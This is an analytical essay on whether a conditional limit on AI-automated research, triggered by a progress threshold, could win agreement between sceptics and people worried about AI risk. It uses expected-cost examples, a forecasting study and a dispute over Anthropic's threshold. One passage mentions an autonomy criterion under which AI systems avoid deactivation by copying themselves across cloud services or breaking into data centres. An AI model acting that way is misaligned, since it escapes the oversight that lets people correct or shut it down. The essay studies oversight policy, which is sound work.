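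False alarms could also lead the sceptic to reject the conditional limit. Suppose again that both people agree about the harm, but the measure has a 10% chance of reporting a crossing when research has stayed below the threshold. This adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $30 billion, or about $2.9 billion, to the sceptic's expected cost, which makes the conditional limit more expensive than no rule. The sceptic would tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most about 7%. False alarms matter less to the worried person, who expects most alarms to be real and whose total expected cost rises only from $25 billion to $26.2 billion.

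Late alarms matter more to the worried person than to the sceptic. If $40 billion of harm occurs before the limit starts, the conditional limit costs the worried person $43 billion, so they would prefer an immediate limit, which costs them $30 billion. They would prefer the immediate limit whenever the harm before the limit starts exceeded about $18 billion. The sceptic would still accept the conditional limit at $40 billion of harm, since it costs them $4.5 billion, compared with $5 billion for no rule.

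The deal is most fragile when either side expects the other to move the threshold. The sceptic may fear that once inspectors are in place, officials will lower it until it restricts ordinary research. A 1 in 14 chance of that is enough to make the sceptic refuse. The worried person may fear that companies will get the threshold raised just before they reach it, so that the limit never applies, and would refuse if the chance of that exceeded about 1 in 7. People who have argued against each other for years could easily distrust each other that much.

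### Opponents who tried to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sustained argument could narrow disagreements about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, all experts in the field. They had eight weeks to read, make forecasts, and debate online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

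The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate wasn't the only reason for that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

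The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude that AI systems had reached a certain level of autonomy. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So even a well-chosen threshold would resolve very little of the long-term disagreement.

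That question was also loosely defined. One requirement was that the AI systems could avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. This could mean copying themselves across several commercial cloud services, or breaking into secure private data centres, which is much harder. Two people could accept the same wording and later disagree about whether an AI system had met it.

Other findings are more encouraging for a conditional rule. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, so much of their disagreement was about timing and about extinction in particular. A conditional rule doesn't need a date, since it takes effect whenever research crosses the threshold. One sceptic also thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as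 a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

The study doesn't directly test IFP's argument, because it didn't ask participants to negotiate a rule and its main question wasn't about automated research. The 2025 pilot survey by METR and the same institute comes closer to testing it. Its superforecasters and AI specialists nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, but they still disagreed widely about the harm. That disagreement is a serious problem for the deal, because it resembles the case of the sceptic who sees no harm in fast progress.

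The superforecasters' reasons do leave room for agreement on a threshold. They doubted that faster AI progress would lead to disaster partly because they expected people to intervene. A threshold is one way to arrange that intervention, so their expectation is a weak reason to reject it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast and concludes that they differ mainly over forecasts, causes, and what intelligence and control are, rather than over moral values. That supports IFP's starting point, but some of the disputed forecasts are about harm, and a threshold for speed would not resolve those.

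Crossing the threshold might not change many minds either. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people can see a basic weakness or poor software that somebody will soon fix. If it takes over more research tasks, they can see the start of an explosion in capabilities or the easy tasks running out. Even so, participants broadly agreed that such an explosion was possible and that people should prepare for it now.

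A threshold should commit people to a response before the evidence arrives. If officials still have to persuade sceptics after the threshold is crossed that the acceleration is real and will last, they lose most of the advantage of having agreed early.

Joint research has a somewhat better record than debate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. A similar result would be useful for automated research, where a bottleneck may slow one part of the work and not another.

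### What happened at Anthropic's threshold

Agreeing on a threshold's wording does not always settle whether it has been crossed. Anthropic, METR and Cotra all applied the same wording of Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress, but disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic then gave two different answers. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model fell short of the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. But a rule that allows both answers still leaves the parties with much to disagree about.

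The threshold also made a tiny difference look important. If the threshold had been 1.5 or 3, the gap between METR's figure of 1.97 and Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2", which Brinsa quotes, would have mattered little. Any exact threshold will cause this kind of dispute when measurements are close to it, which is also when a decision is most urgent.

Still, the shared wording narrowed the disagreement. It gave outsiders a specific claim to check, and by mid-November the argument was mostly about when Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

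That is a better result than the adversarial collaboration achieved, but the test was much easier. Anthropic wrote the rule itself, and crossing the threshold required little that it hadn't already planned. A company facing a halt would have had far more reason to dispute the 1.97 figure. None of the parties represented people who doubt that fast research is dangerous, so the case doesn't show whether those people would accept such a rule.

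### What each camp is trying to protect

People who want an immediate ban care most about irreversible harm. Mowshowitz thinks that if full recursive self-improvement arrives within about a year, it would probably kill everyone. The example of the sceptic and the worried person shows why someone who believes this might reject a conditional limit even if it usually works. Suppose the harm is $1,000 billion instead of $100 billion, and a tenth of it still occurs under the conditional limit. That limit then costs the worried person $79 billion, compared with $30 billion for an immediate one. A ban also doesn't depend on officials noticing in time that the threshold has been crossed. But everyone pays its full cost even if the sceptic is right, which makes it very hard to pass.

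IFP and others who favour conditional limits want to keep the benefits of AI research while the danger remains hypothetical. Some doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary but want a plan in case it is. The weak point of IFP's version is that crossing the threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources. That may reassure the sceptic, but if officials then decided against a limit half the time, the expected cost to the worried person would rise from $25 billion to $43 billion, and an immediate limit would again look better to them.

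Other people worry less about either forecast than about the enforcement apparatus the rule would create. Enforcing a threshold for automated research requires inspectors, confidential data and the power to restrict a company. Once a government has all three, it can easily lower the threshold or use the inspectors for something else. The largest companies can also afford compliance better than startups can, and they would probably help to write the rules. Avoiding such an apparatus is one of IFP's five criteria. People can hold this view without believing that AI is harmless, since a concentration of power could also be hard to undo.

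In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues for going ahead. He has co-authored a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, and writes that he has lost sleep over the question. But he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases such as childhood leukaemia and Alzheimer's, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. He also thinks people will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so those who care about safety should help build it.

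If Clune is right about the benefits, delay is very expensive. If a limit in the example costs $90 billion instead of $30 billion, the conditional limit becomes worse than no rule for both people, though only slightly for the worried one ($61 billion compared with $60 billion). Clune's argument from inevitability is weaker as a case against thresholds, because it gives careful people a reason to take part in the research but doesn't establish how fast the research should go.

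Clune's remaining reason is that he wants to use self-improving systems to make AI safer, which fits rather well with a conditional limit. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search for a model's surprising abilities and weaknesses, and IFP would move staff and chips into work like this after a breach of the threshold. Clune discloses a commercial interest in the research continuing, but someone with his views could accept a threshold that triggered a temporary limit and funding for safety research.

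### Terms that could hold the deal together

To prevent a dispute like the one over Anthropic's threshold, both sides should agree on the measure before they know the result. They would have to specify the index and its version, the baseline, which models count, and how sure evaluators must be. The choice of index alone could decide the outcome. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend for its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The rule should also specify whether forecasts count, since ambiguity on that point allowed Anthropic to give two answers.

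The two sides could test the measure on past data before they sign. For example, OpenAI might have crossed a twofold threshold that applied regardless of cause in 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and the sceptic would probably call that a false alarm. Such a case is much easier to settle when no company's research is at stake. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups are also working together on measures that would show which of the futures they describe is arriving.

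An independent judge should decide whether research has crossed the threshold. When METR assessed Anthropic, it controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence the public saw. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A better rule would give the judge access from the start. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be able to place its staff inside AI companies. IFP also thinks managing the pace will be impossible without a public authority that industry, other governments and both political parties trust.

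One way to earn that trust would be to let each camp choose one member of a panel and have those two choose a third. The panel should be separate from the agency that enforces the limit. Otherwise, it could gain a bigger budget and more power each time it raised an alarm, which is what critics of a lasting apparatus fear.

Graded thresholds would reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose the measure still gives a false alarm 10% of the time, but an alarm first triggers a review that costs $2 billion and catches nine in ten false alarms. The review also delays a justified limit, so $12 billion of harm occurs instead of $10 billion. The total cost is about $3.7 billion for the sceptic and $27.6 billion for the worried person. Both again do better than under their alternatives, whereas without a review the same error rate led the sceptic to reject the rule. If the review took so long that $20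 billion of harm occurred, the worried person would reject the rule, so it needs a deadline for the review.

Scheduled reviews could reduce the fear that somebody will move the threshold. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between February and July 2026, deciding each one itself. It publishes marked-up copies that show what changed, which a shared rule should also require. Under a shared rule, panel members from both camps would have to approve any change, and changes could take effect only on fixed dates. The rule could also expire after, say, three years unless lawmakers renewed it, which would address the worry about a permanent apparatus. To protect the worried person, it shouldn't expire while research is above the threshold.

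The interval between reviews is also a compromise. A threshold that people can change every month offers little security, but one fixed for two years may be useless if AI research changes as quickly as the worried person expects. Six months with an emergency procedure seems reasonable, provided that panel members from both sides must agree to use it.
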